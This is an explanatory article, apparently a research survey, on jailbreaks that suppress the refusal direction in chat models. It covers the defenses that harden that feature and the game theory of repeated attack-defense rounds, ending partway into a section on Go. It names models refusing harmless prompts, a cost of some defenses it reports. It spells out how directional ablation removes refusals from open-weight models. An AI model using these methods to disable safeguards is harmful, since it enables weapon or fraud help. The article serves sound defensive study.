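# Defenses That Harden the Internal Feature an Attack Exploited, and What Attackers Do Next

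## Internal features, the attacks on them, and what counts as winning a round

Developers train chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests, such as those for weapon instructions or a script for defrauding someone. A method that gets around this training is called a jailbreak. Most jailbreaks rely on clever wording, but some target the model's internals. In 2024, researchers found that refusal in many chat models depends on one simple internal signal, and that suppressing it makes a model answer much of what it used to refuse. Defenders have since built on this finding by training models to refuse without the signal, altering it, or monitoring it for signs of trouble. A round consists of one defense and the best attack anyone then finds against it. Judging whether a round leaves the model any safer is harder than it sounds and requires some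 vocabulary.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's list and the lists of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's list. These running totals are the model's activations, and after the last layer they determine which token the model produces next. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterward, govern how each layer computes its update.

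An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a vector, or arrow, in a space with one dimension for each number. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts such as sentiment or truth as directions in this space, with activations that extend further along a direction expressing more of its concept. An internal feature is a pattern in the activations, often a single direction, that represents a concept or controls a behavior.

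The refusal direction takes very little work to define. Run the model on a batch of harmful requests and average the activations at one layer. Do the same with harmless requests, and subtract:

$$r = \text{mean(harmful)} - \text{mean(harmless)}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and that harmful requests averaged (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). Then r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the same direction scaled to length one is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Now take a single harmful request whose activation is x = (7, 1). Its component along the refusal direction is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Ablation of the direction, which hobbyists call abliteration, subtracts exactly that component:

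$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r = (7, 1) - 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4, -3)$$

The component of the new vector along r̂ is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, and the part of x perpendicular to r is unchanged. The same operation moves both averages to the same point, (0.16, −0.12), so later layers can no longer distinguish the two groups by their averages. Removing one direction discards half of what a two-dimensional vector could express, but almost nothing of what a vector with several thousand dimensions could. This is why a model can lose its refusals and keep its skills.

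### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tried this on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference of means at many layers and token positions and kept the one that worked best. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the direction was removed at every layer, refusals fell sharply and the models gave unsafe answers. When the direction, r, was added to the activations, models began refusing harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction only shows that refusal needs it, so the second test was important for showing that the direction is enough to cause refusal.

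An attacker can also make the same change permanently in the weights, without further training or examples of harmful answers. To compare this edit with other jailbreaks, Arditi and colleagues used HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own automatic judge. The edited Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters complied with 78% to 84% of 159 requests, compared with less than 10% for the unedited models. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% when it ran with its default system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the conversation, and 79.9% without it. Anyone who holds the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the 79.9% figure is the relevant one for that attacker.

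The edit did little other damage. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on grade-school mathematics. However, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently, by about two points in most of the largest models.

Attackers who can only write prompts may be exploiting the same feature. In the smallest Qwen model, appending a nonsense string to harmful requests reduced activation along the refusal direction to the level typical of harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues treat this result as preliminary, since they tested one string on one model. They also present their main result as an existence proof and note that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" as much as refusal. Later work, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), finds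 that refusal has more than one direction.

The attack is still in use. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Newer models do not consistently resist the attack better than older ones. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, edited an older and a newer release in each of five pairs and counted the refusals that remained. After edits that remove directions, the newer release kept from 1 percentage point less to 37 points more refusal than the older one. The range was from 26 points less to 34 points more after a different kind of edit, which adjusts the weights until the model processes harmful requests much as it does harmless ones, without looking for a direction.

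### What a defender can do with the feature

The most direct response is to take the attack into training. The developer removes the refusal direction while the model trains, and trains it to refuse anyway. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks generated against it; when the disturbance hits the activations and not the input text, researchers call it latent adversarial training. Harmful and harmless activations can stay as far apart as before. What changes is that refusal no longer hangs on one component. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, think this leaves the attacker too much to work with. An attacker can always estimate the direction again from other prompts or at another layer, and get a usable one. (They have a rival defense to offer, but the objection stands on its own.)

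Their rival changes the feature itself. INSEP fine-tunes the model to shrink the gap between the two groups along r, relative to the spread within each group:

$$d = \frac{(\text{gap between the means})^2}{\text{variance of harmful} + \text{variance of harmless}}$$

In the two-dimensional example, the averages along r̂ are 6.4 and 1.4, a gap of 5, and each group has a variance of 1, so d is 25/2, or 12.5. If the gap narrows to 1, d drops to 0.5, and an attacker who subtracts one average from the other gets a direction that carries little information about harm. Shrinking all the activations together would not help the defender, because the variances would shrink too. Narrowing the gap could also remove refusal, so the training includes terms to preserve the model's original refusals and helpful answers. Refusal then has to depend on some other structure. Other defenses in this family plant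 a decoy signal for the attacker to remove or, in the case of circuit breakers, push the activations behind harmful output away from their original direction so that generation breaks down.

A defender can also read the feature without changing the model, using a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest probe for the example above would compute the component along r̂ and flag anything over 4, including the request at (7, 1), which scores 5. The attacker would then have to keep the score low as well as get a harmful answer. But a probe helps only when the defender runs the model.

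### Who holds the weights

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can see and change, and what resources they have. For attacks on internal features, the most important assumption is whether the attacker has the model's weights.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an attacker has white-box access and can measure every activation and edit every weight. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that users can trivially switch off any filter shipped with the model, and that enough fine-tuning undoes any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make tampering onerous. Brugere and colleagues turn this into rules for a contest. The attacker has unlimited offline computing and picks the layer and the strength of the edit. The defender never sees the attacker's prompts and moves only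 once, before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterward.

A hosted service is a black box to its users, who send text and read the replies while the company can monitor the exchange. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards a careful, hypothetical developer would use: identity checks, classifiers on both requests and replies, suspensions and then bans for suspicious accounts, payments for reported jailbreaks, and retraining every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosts can also push a fix to all users at once. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that outside evaluation had found excessively sycophantic. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues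 put at over 3 million downloads a month.

The more attempts an attacker gets, the more likely at least one is to succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1%, where 90 tries bring the chance to about 60%. If the host bans a user after ten tries, that user's chance is just under 10%. The paper also reports an experiment in which Llama 2 was asked 50 harmful questions in plain words. It gave no answer that a judging model classified as harmful when asked each question once, but when asked each one 100 times, it gave at least one such answer to half of them. Some of the replies were incoherent or beside the point.

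The two settings overlap in places. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model through an interface, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that this can override the model's safeguards even if its weights are never released. Attackers can also use an open model to look for flaws in a similar closed one.

### How a round can end

The best result for the defender is closure, meaning that no tested attack still works within the stated budget. This result covers only those attacks and that budget. Young, for instance, gave every method 100 search trials and says that the remaining refusals do not measure the difficulty for an attacker with a larger budget. To show closure, a defense must also stop adaptive attacks, which are designed against that particular defense, and not only static attacks, which were fixed before the defense existed.

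More modestly, a defense can leave the attack working but make it take more effort. Clymer and colleagues express this as a "safeguard evasion cost" curve, which plots how many of a fixed set of harmful requests an attacker gets answered against the time spent evading safeguards. A good defense shifts the curve toward longer times. If evasion takes more time than the answers would save the attacker, the defense has succeeded even though the attack still works. This reasoning suits a hosted service better than an open model, where one person can do the work and upload the edited weights for everyone else to use.

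Displacement means that the old attack fails but another succeeds by using a different feature or a different kind of input. For example, a model might still refuse harmful requests after an attacker ablates its refusal direction, but comply when the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer for it.

Relocation, in which the feature survives at another layer or along another direction, is easier to miss. In the two-dimensional model, retraining might leave the harmless requests averaging (1, 1) but move the average of the harmful ones to (5, −2). The difference is then (4, −3), which is at right angles to the old r. Removing the old direction leaves the gap between the groups unchanged, so a test that reuses that direction would make the defense look successful. But an attacker can find the new direction immediately by recomputing the averages. Young cites a real case in which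 adversarial safety fine-tuning moved refusal to an earlier layer of a 7-billion-parameter model.

The outcomes can overlap. A feature that has moved may also be harder to find, so a round can end with both a relocated feature and more work for the attacker.

### Reading the scores

Nearly all the evidence about rounds consists of attack success rates, the share of attempts that a judge scores as having worked. The judge is usually a program, and the choice of program can determine the result. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% when the judge looked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when the judge was a language model applying a written grading scheme. On one of the models tested, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English, so they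 contained no refusal but didn't help with the request. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels and also found that the choice of judge was an important source of variation.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing two rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity validly. Comparing a rate based on the best of many attempts with one based on a single attempt fails the first condition, as would comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A round should therefore use the same requests, judge and number of attempts before and after the defense, and change only the defense and the attacker's response to it.

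Even a sound attack success rate can make a defense look better than it is, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026), one defense, combined with a decoy image, brought attack success on Google's Gemini models close to zero, but the models also refused 76% to 100% of harmless prompts. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is often less obvious, and ordinary test questions do not reveal it. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defenses refused under 1% of questions on science, mathematics and coding. But they refused 8 and 16 percentage points more than the undefended model on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger collection built for the same purpose, with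 80,000 prompts.

Loss of capability distorts the rate in the same direction, since a model that produces incoherent text gives no useful help to anyone, including an attacker. Brugere and colleagues therefore multiply three numbers: one minus the harm score, the worst of three behavioral measures (coherence, answering the question asked, and not over-refusing), and the share of the original MMLU score that the model retains. On Llama-3.2-1B, latent adversarial training reduced harm to 0.003, the lowest of any defense on that model, but its over-refusal rate was 86%. Its combined score was 0.087, compared with 0.376 for the same model with no defense.

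## What theory predicts about the next round

Most theory about attack and defense starts from one formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \underset{(x,\,y)}{\text{mean}}\ \Big[\,\max_{\delta\,\in\,\mathcal{S}}\ \text{loss}(x+\delta,\ y;\ \theta)\Big]$$

For each input x with correct answer y, the attacker picks the change δ, from a set 𝒮 of allowed changes, that maximizes the loss, a number measuring how wrong the model is. The developer then looks for the weights θ that minimize the average of these worst losses over all the examples in the data. In latent adversarial training, δ is added to the activations instead of the input. If the final average is close to zero, hardly any change in 𝒮 can fool the model, no matter who searches for one or for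 how long. This result doesn't cover changes outside 𝒮.

The "min" is on the outside, so the defender moves first and the attacker sees that move before replying. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Suppose a defender can harden one of two features, and an attack works only on the feature left alone. Whichever side commits first always loses, because the other can see its choice and respond. If both toss a coin in secret, the attacker wins half the time, and neither side gains from knowing that the other is tossing a coin. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves more generally that the order of play stops mattering when both sides may randomize.

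But randomizing a defense helps only if the attacker can't see which option was chosen. A company that hosts its model can choose again for every request, while a developer who publishes weights makes a single choice that attackers can inspect. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) make a similar distinction in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They treat attacks that use the weights or repeated queries as Stackelberg games, and attacks prepared on a substitute model as simultaneous games. In their tests on image classifiers, attacks prepared on a substitute worked better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended, so just announcing a defense can help an attacker.

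### The cheapest remaining route

Hardening one feature can achieve less than it seems to. In an invented example, an attacker has three routes to a harmful answer, A, B and C, which take 1, 3 and 4 hours of work. Route A might be removing the refusal direction. The attacker always takes the fastest route.

| | Route A | Route B | Route C | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
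| A hardened | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A hardened, B weakened as a side effect | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A and B both hardened | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

A developer who re-runs only the old attack will find that it takes ten times as much effort. The effort an attacker actually needs has only tripled, or doubled if the training also weakened route B. Raising A from 10 to 100 would not change that. If the training had pushed B below 1, the defense would have made the model easier to attack than before.

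*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) builds an economic model on this idea, with British payment cards as its real-world example. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card present rose sharply. In the model, the attacker knows what each of 25 attacks costs, while the defender has only an uncertain estimate. At moderate uncertainty, a defender with a single chance to invest blocks 12 of the attacks and suffers a breach in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who can add protection later blocks only 9 at the start and accepts breaches in 6.1% of rounds, but gets a better return on the money (52.8% against 31.2%) because each breach reveals where to spend next. At high uncertainty, the defender with one chance blocks nothing and is attacked successfully in every round, while the defender who can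 invest later is attacked successfully in 15.7% of rounds.

The developer of an open-weight model has only one chance to set its defenses. Waiting for attackers to reveal the weak link also makes sense only when each breach does little damage. The calculation uses a loss of $25,000 on an asset worth $1 million, so it would be a poor guide for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

### Why alternating responses can cycle

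Retraining after every attack can fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) proves that, with bounded weights, the game between attacker and defender has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change given the order of play. Solving the min-max problem exactly would give the defender's half of it. But in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) show that retraining can miss an equilibrium in about the simplest setting possible.

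The classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. Each feature has its own average, μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1, and is independent of the other features once the class is known. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε. A feature is robust if |μ| is greater than ε. Otherwise it is non-robust, because the attacker can wipe out or reverse the difference between its averages in the two classes.

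With the values from the paper's simulation, μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, a non-robust feature is slightly higher on average in class +1, so the model gives it a positive weight. The attacker responds by shifting class +1 down by 0.02, to an average of −0.01, and class −1 up by the same amount. The feature now points the wrong way, so the model learns a negative weight when the defender retrains on these examples. To hurt this new model, the attacker returns to the original data and shifts class +1 up, to an average of 0.03. The defender retrains again, the weight turns positive, and both sides are back where they started.

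Because each side gives the best reply to the other's last move, the defender learns to exploit traces of an attack that the attacker is about to drop. Balcan and colleagues prove that a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature never keeps its sign in the next round. If the data contain enough such features, ε is more than twice their average, and training penalizes large weights strongly enough, the model never converges.

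At equilibrium, the attacker instead shifts the feature by exactly 0.01, half of what the budget allows, so that both classes average zero. The defender then gains nothing from the feature and ignores it, so no other shift would help the attacker. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, which puts zero weight on all non-robust features.

A defender can make the model robust by training against the attacker's best reply to the current weights, which has a simple formula in this model, instead of against the last attack. In the simulation, 2,000 non-robust features accompany one robust feature that is right 70% of the time. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unattacked inputs and 0% under attack. Training against the best reply gave 70% on both, so it made the model robust but lowered its accuracy on unattacked inputs by 30 points.

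It is unclear how far this carries over to real training. The proof assumes both sides compute perfect replies, and the two methods did about equally well on handwritten digits when the defender took only one small training step per round. In hardening a refusal direction, the closest parallel is probably the choice between training against a stored copy of the direction, which corresponds to last round's attack, and estimating it again as the model changes.

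Training language models to attack and defend against each other doesn't have to produce cycles, at least not quickly. *CHASE* (2026) reports three rounds of such training, scored with StrongREJECT, which measures how much real help a harmful reply gives. Over five attacks held out of training, the defender's average score fell from 0.272 after the first round to 0.162 and then 0.115. The trained attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 62% to 76%, but the replies it obtained became less useful, and its StrongREJECT score fell from 0.47 to 0.22. *CHASE* interprets the shrinking gains as convergence. Three rounds are too few to rule out a slower cycle, and falling scores on the same five attacks are not evidence about how the defender would handle other attacks.

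### Robust to one attack, open to another

The invented example assumed that route B was weakened. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives a setting in which such a trade-off is unavoidable.

The label is again +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability p₀ and its opposite otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each is normally distributed with variance 1 and a small mean of η times the label, where η is proportional to 1/√d. All the features are independent given the label. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but all d together can predict it very accurately.

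One attacker may change every feature a little, by up to 2η each, so it can make the weak features look exactly as they would in the opposite class but can barely change the strong one. The other attacker may change the features by at most 2 in total, and uses all of it to reverse the strong feature.

Now consider an input whose strong feature looks like class +1 and whose weak features look like class −1. It could be a true +1 that the first attacker has altered, or a true −1 altered by the second. The two cases have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, however clever it is. Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such an input, and q the probability that it answers +1 on the reverse mixture. Then

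$$\text{accuracy against the first attacker} = \tfrac12(1 + p - q)$$

$$\text{accuracy against the second attacker} = \tfrac12(1 + q - p)$$

and the two add up to 1. A classifier that trusts only the strong feature, with p₀ = 0.95, scores 95% against the first attacker and 5% against the second. Since stronger attacks may exist within the same limits, the sum is at most 1 in the worst case. Averaged over the two attackers, nothing beats ignoring the input and always answering +1.

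The result requires each attack to have a budget large enough to reverse its target completely. With smaller budgets, the trade-off could be partial or absent. Tramèr and Boneh prove a slightly weaker version for small changes to every feature combined with rotations and shifts of an image. In one worked case, for each attack alone, some classifier errs less than 10% of the time, but every classifier averages at least about 42.5% errors over the two attacks. They also show that an attacker who mixes two kinds of change can beat a linear model more often than one who must choose between them. They caution that their data are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. On real images, they found a milder trade-off, usually 5 to 10% more errors.

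A model that stops relying on its refusal direction has to rely on something else to refuse, and the theorem suggests that attacks may shift to that replacement. The defense is only as good as the replacement is difficult for an attacker to change.

### What erasing a linear feature guarantees

Another line of theory concerns what can still be read from activations after a feature is removed. A linear reader, such as the simplest kind of probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and adds a constant. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear reader can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equivalently, every number in the activation has zero covariance with the class. Ablation met this condition in the two-dimensional example of the refusal direction, where it moved the averages for harmful and harmless requests to the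 same point.

The theorem covers convex losses, which include the usual ones for training classifiers. One direction of the proof uses the fact that the average of a convex loss is never lower than the loss at the average. A linear reader therefore does no better on the real activations than it would if each one sat at the average of its class. If those averages are the same, it does no better than a reader that ignores the activations.

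The method, short for least-squares concept erasure, gets there with the smallest average change to the activations:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here μ is the overall average, W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, P keeps only the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes at most one direction in the rescaled space, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. The erasure can do little damage to other information. After *LEACE* erased gender from a model's representations of short biographies, a standard linear classifier guessed gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

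The guarantee covers only linear readers, because two groups can have the same average but very different distributions. Suppose all harmless requests sit at 0 along some direction, three quarters of the harmful ones at −1, and the rest at +3. Both groups average 0, but a reader that checks whether the value differs from 0 separates them perfectly. Even a linear score can partly distinguish them, since ranking requests from low to high puts the harmful one first in three out of four harmful-harmless pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes this point about AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks one group above another. AUROC isn't a convex loss, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

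A language model's layers are nonlinear, so one layer can extract a concept that no linear classifier could detect in its input and pass it to the next layer in linear form. *LEACE* therefore erases the concept layer by layer, fitting each erasure to activations that the earlier ones have already changed. The paper leaves open whether a model trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. It conjectures that no edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

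This gap lets a model keep refusing after a defense like INSEP has brought the averages closer together. But an attacker with the weights can search for whatever other structure the model then uses to refuse.

### Games with many rounds

Some recent theory is more hopeful about repetition. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, consider a finite list of N attacks. In every round, testing finds each attack that still works with probability at least q. Each repair succeeds, and no later update undoes it. Then

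$$P(\text{some attack still works after } t \text{ rounds}) \le N(1-q)^t$$

With 1,000 attacks and q = 5%, 225 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of closing all of them. If the list keeps growing, for example because models accept increasingly long conversations, the defender still eventually closes each particular attack, but some other attack may be open at any given time.

Repairs that cover whole families of attacks greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. Suppose the 1,000 attacks fall into 10 equal families, and each round tests one attack at random. Fixing all of them takes 7,485 rounds on average if each repair covers only the attack tested, and 29 if it covers the whole family. Hardening an internal feature brings this benefit only if many different prompts work by suppressing that feature.

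The prediction depends mostly on the assumption that repairs last. That assumption fails when hardening one route weakens another, in the trade-off that Tramèr and Boneh describe, and in every round of the cycle. Majumdar and Chavan themselves point to evidence that further fine-tuning can disrupt earlier safety training.

They also work out when an attacker should give up. Let m be the rate at which the defender finds flaws first, and μ (now a rate, not an average) the speed of repair after a breach. Searching stops paying once

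$$m\,\mu \ \ge\ \frac{v\,r}{c}$$

where v is what a working attack earns per unit of time, r is how fast a unit of effort finds one, and c is the cost of that effort. A hosted service can raise either rate, although the defender may find full deterrence more expensive than the losses it would prevent. For published weights, μ is close to zero, and no realistic amount of testing before release makes up for that.

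Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, reach a more pessimistic result. Their attacker disguises a request with k skills, such as metaphor, role-play or a rare language, and chooses the combination that the defender handles worst. The defender divides a fixed budget of effort among the combinations. If there is only one type of harmful request, and defending against one combination doesn't help against the others, the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is 1 − B/N, where B is the budget and N is the number of combinations. With 20 skills and a budget of 10, the attacker succeeds 50% of the time using one skill and 99.1% of the time using three, because there are 1,140 three-skill combinations. Wu and colleagues concede that combining more skills can make the answers less useful.

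The result depends almost entirely on transfer, meaning how much effort spent defending one combination also protects the others. If that effort counted in full for all the others, a budget of 1 would stop every attack in the example. The general model includes transfer between defenses, but it can never be negative. The model therefore excludes the case that should worry someone hardening a single feature, in which the defense makes another attack easier.

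They also propose that the defender mislead the attacker by answering some malicious requests with harmless, empty replies, so that the attacker settles on a fake weak spot where the defender has concentrated its effort. In the model, this removes the advantage the attacker gets from having many combinations. It would not fool an attacker who can check the replies.

The most reassuring theorem comes from Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They train one model to play both attacker and defender, while a reward model scores each reply, giving harmful ones negative scores. They prove that at equilibrium the defender replies safely to any prompt. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt drew a negative score, the attacker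 would send it every time and push the average below zero, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium.

Each step of the argument rests on an assumption that may not hold. The reward model decides what counts as safe, so its judgments have to be right. Refusal has to score exactly zero. Training has to reach the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues call challenging in practice and which Balcan and colleagues show can fail even for a linear classifier. *MAGIC* (2026) adds that the guarantee covers only the average score of replies to a prompt. If nine replies in ten score 0.2 and the tenth scores −1, the average is still positive, but an attacker who asks often enough will get the unsafe reply. *MAGIC* also derives a stronger guarantee that covers every reply the defender might give, but it too holds only at equilibrium.

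*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some models no filter much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The attacker hides the request in a puzzle that the model can solve but that takes more computation than the filter can do. The proof doesn't cover a probe that reads the model's activations after it has solved the puzzle.

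### Assumptions that language models break

The min-max formula needs a set 𝒮 of allowed changes. For images, 𝒮 can be all changes too small to notice. A jailbreak, however, can be any text, and an attacker who has the model's weights can edit any weight. A developer who trains against the removal of one direction has chosen a particular 𝒮, and even a perfect result would cover only the changes in that set. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, argues that the field's problems are less clearly defined than the older ones about images, and harder to solve and evaluate.

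The loss is another problem. Both players in the formula optimize the same quantity in opposite directions, but developers can't train directly on "harmful or not", which jumps from 0 to 1, so they use a smooth stand-in. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that this substitution voids the guarantee even for ordinary classifiers. Minimizing a stand-in that always lies above the true error is safe. But maximizing it, as the attacker does during training, need not produce an error, so the model may train against attacks that were never the worst ones. The paper proposes giving each player its own objective.

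No one solves the inner maximization for text either. Mądry and colleagues could argue that they came close for images, because searches from many starting points ended at similar losses. Text is made of discrete tokens, which makes this kind of search much harder. Liu and colleagues note that some earlier attempts to include it in training took hours per attack. Defenders usually train against weaker attacks than the ones that come later.

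Perhaps the largest gap in the theory is that Balcan and colleagues, like Tramèr and Boneh, treat features as fixed. In their analyses, training decides how much weight each feature gets but cannot alter a feature or create a new one, whereas training a language model does both. We therefore can't tell from the theorems whether a hardened model will come to recognize harm through a structure that is hard to suppress, or whether its old feature will merely relocate.

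## Repeated rounds in image recognition and Go

Image recognition and the board game Go have the longest records of attackers and defenders responding to each other. Most of the defenses trained networks on attacked inputs, not on the networks' activations. But the networks' features could change between rounds, a case the theorems don't cover.

### Adversarial training of image classifiers

An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Mądry and colleagues turned their min-max formula into a training loop to prevent this. The inner step is a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient lists, for each pixel, how much the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. PGD nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has moved past the allowed limit, and repeats.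 The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. According to *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022), Mądry and colleagues argued that a network robust to PGD would also be robust to a wide range of other attacks.

How wide depends on the limit. One common limit caps the change to each number in the image separately, and another caps the length of the whole change, treated as a vector. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual caps are 8/255, or about 0.031, for any single number and 0.5 for the length. Changing every number by 0.031 gives a length of

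$$0.031 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.7$$

which is more than three times the length cap. Changing one number by 0.5 respects the length cap but is 16 times the cap for a single number. A classifier trained under either limit has therefore never seen many of the changes that the other one allows.

*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) exploited a gap of this kind in a handwritten-digit classifier released by Mądry's group. The group had trained it to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack kept the total change across all pixels small, so it could alter some pixels by more than 0.3 and still leave the digit easy to read. Training failed at every limit above 0.3, so raising the limit did not fix the problem. At a limit of 0.5, training could not have succeeded, because an attacker could turn every pixel the same gray.

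Training a classifier against one kind of image change can make it more vulnerable to others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against elastic deformation, which warps a picture as if it were printed on rubber, gave little protection from other attacks and sometimes weakened the classifier against them. Tramèr and Boneh, who proved that such a trade-off can be unavoidable, cite cases in which training against pixel noise weakened classifiers against small rotations and shifts. An attacker who may shift an image by up to three pixels in each direction can try all 49 possible positions with almost no effort.

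### Defenses that only hid the gradient

Some defenses seemed to fix the weakness but left it mostly intact. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The designers had presented these defenses as secure against attackers who have the model's weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which make altered images that fool the classifier hard to find by following the gradient, but don't eliminate them.

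A defense can round every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD, which uses the gradient to choose its changes, fails. A slightly larger change can still move the pixel to the next level and fool the classifier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls such gradients shattered. Other defenses randomize the network or its input, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. Still others pass the image through the network so many times that the gradient explodes or vanishes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner built an attack for each case. Against rounding, for example, an attacker can compute the gradient through a smooth approximation of the rounding and then test the resulting image on the real classifier.

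*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that it is a warning sign when a defense stops white-box attacks but not black-box ones. An attacker who sees more should never do worse, so the white-box search itself must be failing. Researchers came to treat a list of five warning signs as a sufficient test, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the list misses some cases, which matters especially for defenses that add random noise.

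Adversarial training survived the 2018 re-test, and researchers have improved it since. Classifiers are usually compared on RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) drew ten CIFAR-10 classifiers from it, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. The paper treats the top one, published in 2023, as the state of the art, but the leaderboard has newer entries. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 models from it for the same test, dating from 2018 to 2024. The 2023 classifier still gets about three in ten images wrong under attack. Its score is an upper limit on its robustness, because AutoAttack does not adapt to the defense and the test covers only one kind of change.

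### How a superhuman Go program lost

Go has an advantage over image recognition as a test because its rules determine who won. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

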